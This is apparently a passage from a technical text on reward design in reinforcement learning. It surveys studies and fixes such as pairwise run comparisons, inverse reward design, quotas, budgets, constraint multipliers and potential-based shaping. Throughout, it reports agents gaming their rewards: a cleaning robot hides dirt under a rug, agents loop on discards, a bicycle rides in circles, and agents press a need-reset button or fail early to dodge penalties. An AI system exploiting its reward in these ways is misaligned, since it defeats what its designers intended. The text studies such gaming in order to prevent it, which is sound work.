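The near-tie was a warning about the sensor reward. The sensor's count rises as soon as the robot picks up or covers a piece of dirt, so walking to the bin takes time but earns no reward. An agent later trained on the sensor reward delivered no dirt.

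A scripted policy can show that a reward is bad, but it can't show that a reward is good, because there may be a better way to cheat that the script doesn't try. Value iteration on a small version of the task covers every policy, but only for that version, so it makes sense to do both.

### Comparing whole runs

Designers usually find it hard to say how many points a behaviour deserves, but they can often say which of two runs is better. If the reward gives the worse run a higher return, something is wrong.

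*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. It compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. For nine papers, the researchers had enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. This happens when the many small rewards for driving half the route add up to more than the single penalty for the crash, or when the car loses points for standing still.

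The two remaining rewards failed a stricter test, which asks how much risk of a crash a reward will tolerate. Suppose a completed trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance of success, p, satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so driving earns more than not driving as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine rewards and compared the results with US accident figures. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would still earn more than not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world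 safety standards don't apply.

The reward that defines the task should have the proper crash penalty from the start. In training, a penalty that large might teach an agent that still drives badly never to drive. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent improves.

Their survey covered 19 papers. They judged that at least 13 added rewards for particular ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only the outcome. In one of those papers, the researchers noted that their car did not take the best line through bends because the reward kept it in the centre of the track. The eight research teams that explained how they had designed their reward had all used trial and error.

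### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single pair of runs gives a yes or no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of many pairs into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person ranks a set of runs, the designer ranks the same runs by their return under the written reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

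coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, with 1 meaning complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

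Here are four runs of the survival game, each 200 steps long, with returns calculated without discounting:

| Run | Return if a discard earns 0.1 | Return if a discard earns 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meals, no discards | 10 | 10 |
| 5 meals, 100 discards | 15 | 9 |
| 1 meal, 180 discards | 19 | 8.2 |
| No meals, 200 discards | 20 | 8 |

The designer would rank the runs in the order listed, from top to bottom. With a reward of 0.1 per discard, ranking the runs by return reverses all six pairs, so the coefficient is −1. With a reward of 0.04, all six pairs match the designer's order and the coefficient is 1.

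The score depends heavily on which runs the designer includes. Suppose the sample came only from beginners who clear out their packs and then find some food. One run has no discards and no meals, another has five discards and one meal, and a third has ten discards and three meals. Even with a reward of 0.1 per discard, their returns of 0, 1.5 and 4 are in the right order, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. The sample therefore needs at least one run that repeats the easiest loop of actions that earns reward. Muslimani and colleagues likewise recommend including runs with clearly different behavior, and they produced theirs by partly training agents on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 such runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

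A high score can also hide one serious disagreement, because every pair counts equally. Their example uses the driving returns of 10, 0 and −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while a person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer should look at the disagreeing pairs as well as the score.

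Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes neither the optimal policy nor the coefficient. Potential-based shaping, which adds an extra reward that preserves the optimal policy, also leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided the runs have no end point and start from the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Many of the rewards came from the participants in the earlier study by Booth and colleagues. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 runs and watch video clips of them. Each person worked under three conditions:

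| Information about the two rewards | Better reward chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The four numbers only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Numbers and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Numbers, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When shown only the numbers, 55 percent of participants did no better than guessing. That fits what Booth and colleagues found, since it is hard to tell from four numbers what they will add up to. But the test favoured the coefficient. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task metric, so it contained no human errors, and participants only had to choose between two finished rewards.

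*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used a harder task. It had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. This time one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

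Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The average of 20 percent has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that means one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four hardly ever did, so one more working reward would have doubled the group's average.

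Participants who had the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. Because tuning remained slow, the researchers also built a smooth version that a program can maximize directly to learn a reward from people's choices. In three simulated control tasks, this version did as well as or better than the usual training method.

### Choosing the weights by comparison

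Designers can also use comparisons between runs to choose the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose starting with a list of everything the designer wants and asking why each item matters, until only the basic goals are left. This step alone could have prevented the stone-throwing, because only eating would have remained on the list.

A program sets the weights for the remaining goals by making up pairs of outcomes and asking the designer to choose between them. Suppose discarding had stayed on the list and a meal were worth 1. If the designer prefers one extra meal to ten extra discards, a discard must be worth less than 0.1. If they also prefer the meal to twenty discards, it must be worth less than 0.05. When there are more weights, the program picks each question so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations,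 and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

These questions are about totals over a whole run, which most participants in Hungry Thirsty did not think about. The method assumes that the designer answers consistently and that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable outcomes. Shi and Knox present the procedure and its mathematics but do not test it on people.

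### Automating the trial and error

Many researchers now leave the revisions to a language model. The model writes the reward as a short program, an agent trains on it, and the model uses the results to revise the program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots, with equal amounts of training.

The paper shows how much the wording of a reward can matter. In one round, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never did. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. The paper suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the weights.

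One of the methods, CARD, checks a new reward before training by testing whether it ranks successful runs from earlier rounds above failed ones. This check is close to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with only two grades, and it likewise can't catch a loop that no earlier agent has found. CARD did not clearly outperform the other methods, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this check. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as how to summarize the training results for the language model, and only four clearly helped.

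Automation doesn't help if the score that guides it is wrong. On a benchmark with a simulated human-shaped robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. To test whether training alone was to blame, the team wrote scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

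Only two people rated the videos, and both had worked on the paper, but the scripts don't depend on anyone's opinion. The designer can also use a script that cheats to test the task metric as well as the written reward, since a program that searches for high scores will exploit a faulty metric too.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these tests are meant to catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that the agent should allow for mistakes. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environment the designer wrote it for.

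Suppose the designer of the survival game had only tested it with food five steps from the camp. A meal then earns 0.2 per step, so an agent that gets 0.1 per discard chooses to eat. It would also eat if a discard earned 0.04 or nothing. The designer had no reason to notice the difference, so the agent should consider all three values about equally likely to be what the designer meant.

Now the agent moves to a place where food is twenty steps away, and the three values no longer agree. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

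| Policy | Discard worth 0 | Discard worth 0.04 | Discard worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating one meal after another | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Discarding forever | 0 | 4 | 10 |

A cautious agent can choose the policy with the best worst case. Eating guarantees 4.5 and discarding guarantees nothing, so it eats.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the idea as a probability. If w is the reward the designer intends, the chance of writing down a reward w′ is proportional to

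exp(β × V)

Here V is the return, under the intended reward w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in the designer's test environment. The number β represents the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. The agent works backwards from w′ to compute a probability for each reward the designer might have intended.

The researchers tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The designer's map contained grass, dirt and a target. The test map also contained lava, which the reward did not account for. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. The agent that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, because the designer's map gave no evidence about what lava was worth. This agent also did better on a map where one sensor read lava as the target. Its advantage shrank when it had to rely on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and the target.

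Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many of their participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts but not in others. P23's reward is a good example. But inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. This assumption fails in the original survival game, so an agent using the method there would take the written reward as evidence that the designer wanted stones thrown.

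The model of human error is also very simple. It assumes that a designer usually picks a good reward and sometimes errs, but the participants in Hungry Thirsty tended to make the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that future versions should allow for systematic errors like this.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. An agent that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method also has to solve a planning problem to reason about the designer, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. It works only if the intended reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. They considered only weighted sums of features, so if the features leave out what the designer cares about, no choice of weights will express it.

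## Changing the amounts and limiting repeat payments

When a check shows that the written reward favours throwing stones, the simplest repairs change one number or add one rule. The table shows six of these repairs applied to the survival game. As before, a discard earns 0.1 and a meal earns 1, except where a repair changes these amounts. The agent starts with an empty pack.

| Change to the reward | Return from only discarding | Return from only eating |
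|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.5 |
| A discard earns nothing | 0 | 4.5 |
| A discard earns 0.04 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A meal earns 2.5 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Every step costs 0.1 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Picking up a stone costs 0.1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Only the first five discards earn 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

All of these changes except the time penalty make eating the option with the higher total reward. They differ in how well they work when the game changes and in how much they slow learning.

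### Deleting or outweighing the small reward

If a clear pack matters only because it helps the agent eat, the designer can delete the reward for discarding. Eating is then the best policy however far away the food is, because nothing else is rewarded. But the agent now gets no reward until it first eats, which it may never do.

How much the small rewards help depends on the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When only reaching the goal earned a reward, 11 of 20 agents learned the task. When agents also got small rewards for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, all 20 learned it. In a second game, KeyCorridor, all 20 agents learned without the extra rewards, though they took longer to start solving it than agents that got them.

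An agent without small rewards can also learn to do nothing useful. Renna's (2023) thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter*, describes a simulated gripper that has to push an object to a target. The agent earned 1 point for success, lost 1 point for pushing anything out of bounds, and earned nothing for all other steps. Renna trained agents with three standard algorithms, and none learned the task. Two of the agents ended up turning on the spot until time ran out. They had never experienced a success, and turning avoided the penalty.

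If the designer does care a little about a clear pack, the discard reward can stay as long as it is below the break-even value of 0.045. A reward of 0.04 leaves little margin, because discarding becomes optimal again if the food is just three steps further away. At 0.01, eating remains the better choice for trips of up to 69 steps, though even a reward that small can delay an agent that has not yet learned to find food.

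If meals and discards are the only sources of reward, raising the reward for a meal to 2.5 has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the discard reward to 0.04. Otherwise, raising the meal reward also makes meals count for more relative to everything else. Suppose the agent loses a point whenever it falls off a cliff, and a shortcut to the food runs along the edge. With meals worth 2.5 times as much, the shortcut is worth taking at 2.5 times the risk of falling. Reward clipping may also reduce the larger meal reward, which would undo the repair.

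### Charging for time and for repetition

In the survival game, a penalty on every step doesn't hurry the agent towards its food, because the game never ends and every policy receives the same penalty. A penalty of 0.1 per step lowers every return by 10 points and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

If starving ends the game for good, the charge does change the ranking, but in the wrong direction. The agent now does best by discarding until it starves, which earns 0.1 and loses 0.1 on every step, for a return of zero. Eating constantly has a return of −5.5, and fetching one meal just before starvation, which was the best policy without the charge, has a return of about −0.2.

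Renna's gripper agents ran into this problem when they lost 1 point at every step and gained 1 for success. Two of the three learned to fail as fast as they could, ending the game after an average of about six and eight steps, compared with about 90 for an agent acting at random. Failing carried the same penalty as any other step, and it stopped further losses. With the 300-step limit and the discount factor of 0.99 in these experiments, the penalty for failure would have had to be about 95 points before waiting for the time limit became better than failing at once. A per-step penalty is useful when success ends the task, but only if the penalty for failure is larger than the step penalties avoided by failing early.

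Penalizing repetition is more precise. If the agent loses 0.1 for picking up a stone and gains 0.1 for discarding it, the loop yields no net reward, but an agent that starts with a full pack is still rewarded for emptying it. The two amounts have to match. A penalty of 0.05 leaves a net reward of 0.05 per loop, which is still above break-even. A penalty of 0.5 would stop the loop but also discourage the agent from picking up a tool it needs. Potential-based shaping matches these amounts systematically.

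Osei tried directly penalizing the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug. The robot lost 2 points each time it covered a piece of dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. It stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin, compared with none before. Its score on the dirt sensor stayed at 23.

The penalty alone was not enough, because the robot also had to discover the longer route to the bin. Osei therefore recorded 20 runs of a script that delivers dirt and drew half of each training batch from them. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the recordings, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero. Osei trained and tested the robot on a single layout, so the fix may not work elsewhere.

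Osei also proves a guarantee for a stricter version. Every improvement in the sensor score comes from a piece of dirt that the robot has delivered, covered or failed to deliver. If the program allows at most K covers and failed deliveries in total, the number of deliveries is at least the improvement in the sensor score minus K. Osei did not train an agent under such a cap. The guarantee is also weak for a robot that does nothing, which satisfies it with no deliveries because the sensor score doesn't improve. Like any penalty for a particular exploit, the cap also depends on the designer knowing what the exploit is.

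### Paying only the first few times

The designer can also limit how many discards earn a reward, instead of reducing the reward for each one. If only the first five earn anything, the best plan is to throw five stones and then eat for the rest of the game, for a return of about 4.8. After the first five, discarding earns nothing, so any meal is better. A cap therefore works even if the designer doesn't know how far away the food is, which they would need to know to choose a smaller reward.

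The agent must be able to see how many paid discards it has left. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, which makes its value hard to learn. The designer also has to decide when the count resets. Suppose it resets whenever the agent dies and reappears, and there is a pond three steps from the camp. Throwing five stones and then drowning takes eight steps and earns 0.5, or about 0.06 per step, compared with 0.05 per step for eating.

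OpenAI's researchers used quotas for their Minecraft agent in 2022. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, they estimated how many of each item a human player would gather on the way to a diamond pickaxe and rewarded the agent only up to that number. They sorted the items into four tiers, with base rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and divided each base reward by the item's quota, which is why a single plank earned so little.

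Filling every quota earns 24 points, the same as making three diamond pickaxes. The researchers set no limit on rewards for diamonds or diamond pickaxes, because they wanted the agent to keep getting them. A designer of the survival game could likewise limit how many discards earn a reward but not how many meals do.

The quotas did not remove every conflict between early and late rewards. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for its next tool. Quotas also can't stop early rewards from dominating learning. When the researchers removed a penalty that kept the agent close to the behaviour it had learned from human players, the agent learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before this training. The researchers think it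 forgot its other skills while it practised these.

### A budget for progress

A quota limits how many events earn a reward, while a budget limits the total reward and spreads it over the agent's progress. Renna's experiments include one reward with a budget and one without.

The reward without a budget gave the gripper 2 points for each step that brought it closer to the object and the object closer to the target. It gave 1 point for a step that did only one of these, even if the other distance grew, and subtracted 1 point for a step that did neither. It added 100 points for success and subtracted 100 for failure.

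An agent trained with DQN earned 404 points under this reward by moving back and forth, without ever succeeding. (The thesis lists the run as 30 steps long, but at 2 points per step it must have lasted at least 202.) An agent trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, pushed the object to the target in 24 steps and earned only 122 points. Both totals are undiscounted.

Renna then set a budget of 100 points for covering the whole distance. The gripper earned a share of it only when the total distance fell below its previous minimum, so moving away and coming back earned nothing. But Renna also changed the task:

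| Reward | Scene | Training | DQN success | PPO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | Fixed, one obstacle | 1 million steps | 0% | 100% |
| Budget | Random, three obstacles | 1 million steps | 22% | 0% |
| Budget, with easier scenes first | Random, three obstacles | Up to 9 million steps | 58%, later 1% | 73% |

The 100 percent in the first row means only that PPO solved a single, unvarying scene. The budget rules out the back-and-forth loop by design, but we can't tell from these results how much it helped, because the scenes and the length of training also changed.

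With the loop gone, the penalty for failure became the main problem. After a million steps, the PPO agent had earned about 6 of the 100 points available for progress and was again turning on the spot to avoid the penalty. The PPO agent that succeeded 73 percent of the time still turned on the spot whenever an obstacle stood between it and the object. Its success rate fell to 22 percent with five obstacles.

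In the survival game, a budget could reward the agent each time its pack held fewer objects than ever before. Emptying a pack of ten might earn 0.05 per object, and picking up a stone to drop it again would earn nothing. But the agent gets the reward only once, so if the pack fills up again later, nothing encourages the agent to clear it.

### Rewards that fade and recover

One way around this is to make the reward for discarding grow with the time since the last discard, much as food is worth less right after lunch but worth having again by evening. Suppose the reward grows by 0.005 for every step since the last discard, up to a maximum of 0.1. An agent that discards on every step then earns 0.005 each time, and one that waits twenty steps earns 0.1. Both average 0.005 per step, a tenth of what eating earns. The best plan is to eat and to discard an object occasionally between meals.

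The designer of such a reward has to control how fast it recovers rather than how large it gets. If it recovered fully within two steps, discarding would again earn more than eating.

The small rewards in Metoyer's DoorKey experiments follow this pattern. The agent has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little on every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total need is the sum of the squares of these numbers, so it starts at 0.75. The reward on each step is the drop in total need, which is negative when the total rises.

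This design caps the total reward for reducing need. If the total need goes from 0.75 to 0.5, then up to 0.6, then down to 0.1, the rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.5. They add up to 0.65, the difference between the first and last values. Since the total need can't fall below zero, no sequence of actions can earn more than 0.75, and Metoyer proves that this also holds with discounting. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 additional point.

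For comparison, Metoyer trained 20 agents with a fixed, uncapped bonus for every pickup and every change to a door. All 20 exploited the bonus. They picked up an object about 297 times per game and earned about 77 points from bonuses, so the goal hardly mattered.

Agents whose needs grew back typically first solved the game after about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. Metoyer had expected needs that grow back to put the agent under time pressure and speed up learning, but concludes that the speed came from the one-time rewards for subgoals such as picking up the key. When each event earned its reward only once per game, all 20 agents learned the task and none fell into a loop, although an earlier version with one-time rewards had failed in all ten of its runs.

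Needs that grew back quickly were harmful:

| Steps for a need to grow from 0 to 1 | Agents that kept repeating rewarded events |
|---|---|
| 160 | 0 of 20 |
| 60 | 4 of 20 |
| 40 | 9 of 20 |
| 30 | 18 of 20 |

These agents earned a lower return than they would have by solving the game. In a group whose needs grew back in twenty steps, agents kept picking up and dropping the key while their other two needs stayed high, and they lost more than a point per game from their needs alone. With the cap, the reward as written still favoured solving the game, but the agents failed to learn to do so. The effect also depended on the task, since the KeyCorridor agents had stopped repeating such loops by the end of training.

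### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer next gave the agents a button that set all their needs to zero. Pressing it earned the same reward as meeting the needs properly. Across four versions of the DoorKey experiment, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without the button and 2 of 80 learned it with the button. In KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

An agent can earn more here by reaching the goal than by only pressing the button. Without reaching the goal, it can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, Metoyer found a route that reached the goal with a return of at least 1.46, pressing the button once or twice along the way. The trained agents got about 0.7. Their choices stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one game in six.

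Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which is often enough to keep its needs low and collect nearly all of the 0.75. It then has little more to gain from meeting its needs, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. If so, a cap can preserve the optimal policy without ensuring that the agent learns it.

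Subtracting points for each button press worked when the penalty was large enough. At 0.01 points per press, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and at 0.1 all 20 did, though more slowly than without a button. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing the button at the 0.1 penalty. Removing the small rewards altogether would also have been better than leaving the button without a penalty, since 11 of 20 agents learned from the goal alone, compared with 1 of 20 with that button in the matching setup. A designer who gives the stone-thrower a reward that fades and recovers should therefore look for the easiest way for the agent to satisfy the need. For example, if a sensor measures how full the pack is, the agent might learn to cover the sensor.

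### Letting a search choose the amounts

In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a program to set the numbers in the reward. Each candidate reward covered four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Each event had a weight, an amount by which it reduced the need, and a rate at which the need grew back. Two search methods each tried 120 candidates, training new agents on two games for every candidate.

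The reward function that Metoyer selected from the more elaborate search rewards only the first pickup, the first drop and the first door in each game. The need for new views is the only one that builds up again after being met. The search produced these one-time rewards for subgoals without anyone building them in. Plain random search produced a reward function that did about as well on the two training games.

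| Game | Goal reward only | Searched reward | Hand-designed needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (used in the search) | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| UnlockPickup (used in the search) | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| A harder KeyCorridor (new) | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The numbers show how many agents learned each game. On the new game, the searched reward helped, but the hand-designed one did far better. It had an advantage because it rewarded only picking up the key and opening the locked door. The new game has several doors, and Metoyer suspects that agents with the searched reward got their one-time reward for opening a door that didn't matter. A designer who rewards only the first instance of an event has to make sure that instance is likely to be a useful one.

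The reward found by the search was no safer against the reset button, which was not in any of the games used in the search. With the button added, only 4 of 20 agents learned DoorKey, and average success over training fell from 83 to 14 percent. Agents rewarded only for the goal averaged 29 percent. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the games used for the search.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

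All of these repairs still add the small reward to the large one, so the designer has to find suitable relative weights for them. This quickly gets difficult with several aims. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a navigation task with up to three side conditions: looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time, and having energy left 99 percent of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty sizes per condition. With the first two conditions, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did the task well. With all three conditions, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and did the task well.

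They propose stating the side conditions as limits. The designer of the survival game would reward only meals and require that the pack be full on no more than 10 percent of steps. During training, the program subtracts a penalty, λ (lambda), for each step with a full pack, and adjusts it after every batch of experience:

λ ← λ + η × (share of steps with a full pack − 0.10)

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment, and λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, never goes below zero. With η at 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.1 if the agent's pack is full on 30 percent of steps and drops by 0.03 if it is full on 4 percent. The agent never earns anything for throwing more stones, and once it meets the limit comfortably, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the agent can concentrate on eating.

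The designer chooses a percentage, which is easier to judge than a weight. But the limit has to describe the condition the designer cares about rather than the action that usually produces it. If the rule required the agent to discard something on at least 10 percent of steps, the agent would pick up stones just to discard them.

Limits also avoid a problem with bonuses and penalties in tasks that can end early. Roy and colleagues point out that a bonus can lead an agent to prolong the task and a penalty can lead it to end the task quickly, as Renna's gripper agents did. A limit on the share of steps in which a behaviour occurs can require or forbid that behaviour without switching between bonuses and penalties.

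The method can become unstable when the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, because the penalty keeps growing until it causes violent changes in behaviour. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights, including the one on the main task, add up to 1. Unmet limits can then leave almost no weight for the main task, so Roy and colleagues add success at the main task as a further requirement. Roy's doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes this work, concludes that there is no universal way to specify a reward and that designers have to choose tools to suit the application.

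### Rewards that change over generations

Adjusting λ during training still requires a target from the designer. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested whether a population could correct its own rewards without such a target. The simulated creatures eat plants, reproduce and die, and all learn a single shared policy. At first they earned 0.3 points per unit of food, 1 per offspring and 0.3 per coin, and lost 1 for dying early. The coins were useless, and collecting them took time away from eating and mating.

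Bailey gradually increased the supply of coins. When the rewards stayed fixed, every population died out, although those that kept learning lasted about 50% longer. The creatures kept collecting coins as their numbers collapsed.

In other runs, each mother passed on slightly altered rewards. She compared the reward she had collected from each source with an expectation inherited from her own mother. Her offspring got a higher reward for coins if she had collected more from coins than expected, and a lower one if she had collected less. This rule alone would strengthen whatever a creature already did a lot. But creatures that spent their time on coins had fewer offspring, so the lower coin rewards spread. The average reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04, and 18 of 22 populations survived. The creatures still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food for them.

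The rewards also adapted when Bailey made coins directly helpful or harmful. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward rose to the maximum of 1 and the reward for eating plants fell. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, their reward fell almost to zero and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply grew faster, all 12 died out before their rewards could adapt. All 12 populations also died out when the supply of ordinary coins grew at the faster rate and the creatures' bodies could evolve as well as their rewards.

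The original rewards may not have favoured extinction. Bailey notes that the creatures would have earned more under the same rewards by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more offspring, but that they did not discover this in time. The fixed-reward populations may therefore have died out because of an exploration failure, and changing the rewards made the better behaviour easier to learn.

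The method depends on failure limiting which rewards are passed on. A creature that starved left no further offspring, so its rewards became rarer. The stone-thrower reappears in the camp each time it starves, so nothing would lower its reward for discarding. To use this method, the designer would have to run many agents and let only those that stay fed pass on their rewards, which means using the task metric again to select which agents reproduce.

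## Paying for progress so that loops earn nothing

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes from their paper. On such a circle the bicycle gets closer to the goal for about half of each lap and further away for the rest. The agent earned a reward on the first part and lost nothing on the second. (The list *Specification Gaming Examples* has the agent circling the goal, which is not what Randløv and Alstrøm described.)

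In a similar story, a soccer-playing agent received a reward for touching the ball as well as for scoring. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes the agent as "vibrating" against the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. *Specification Gaming Examples* credits the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that introduced the standard remedy.

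One way to stop the vibrating is to limit how much an agent can earn from the ball per game. Andre and Teller (1999) did this in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, where they bred programs for a simulated soccer team over many generations. They listed six kinds of success, from getting near the ball to winning, and scaled them so that each outweighed all the earlier ones combined. Once a team could score goals, its points for kicking had almost no effect. This worked only because the points for kicking had a fixed maximum per game. The team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup.

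### A potential for every state

Ng and colleagues let the designer reward progress without setting a maximum. The designer gives each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary, or base, reward. A move to a much better state earns something, and a move back costs something. This is potential-based shaping.

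Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short road. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for the move into the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent does best by going back and forth forever. If the designer instead gives the four positions before the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as it did without the added rewards.

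The same cancellation happens on any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After n steps only two terms remain:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent has returned to its starting state, sₙ is s₀ and the total is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀). This is at most zero when the potential is nonnegative, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

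### Why the optimal policy stays the same

In a game that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) does too, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

The argument also works for a single action. Shaping changes the value of taking action a in state s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. The proof also holds for negative potentials. A loop can then earn a little, but shaping still gives no policy a long-run advantage over another.

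The base reward and its shaped version rank all policies identically, so they are one of the rare pairs that are unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Ng and colleagues also prove that for any addition that isn't potential-based, there is an environment in which it changes the optimal policy. A cap or a one-time reward may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular game, but the designer has to check.

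### The discard reward as a potential

To apply this to the survival game, the designer first removes the reward for discarding, leaving 1 for a meal as the only base reward. The designer then assigns a potential of 0.1 to an uncluttered pack and zero to a cluttered one. The table compares this with the old flat reward of 0.1 per discard. The comparison uses a discount factor of 0.99, a pack that starts cluttered, and one step each for discarding an object and picking one up.

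| What the agent does | Flat reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discards an object and clears the pack | 0.1 | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 |
| Picks up an object and clutters it again | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
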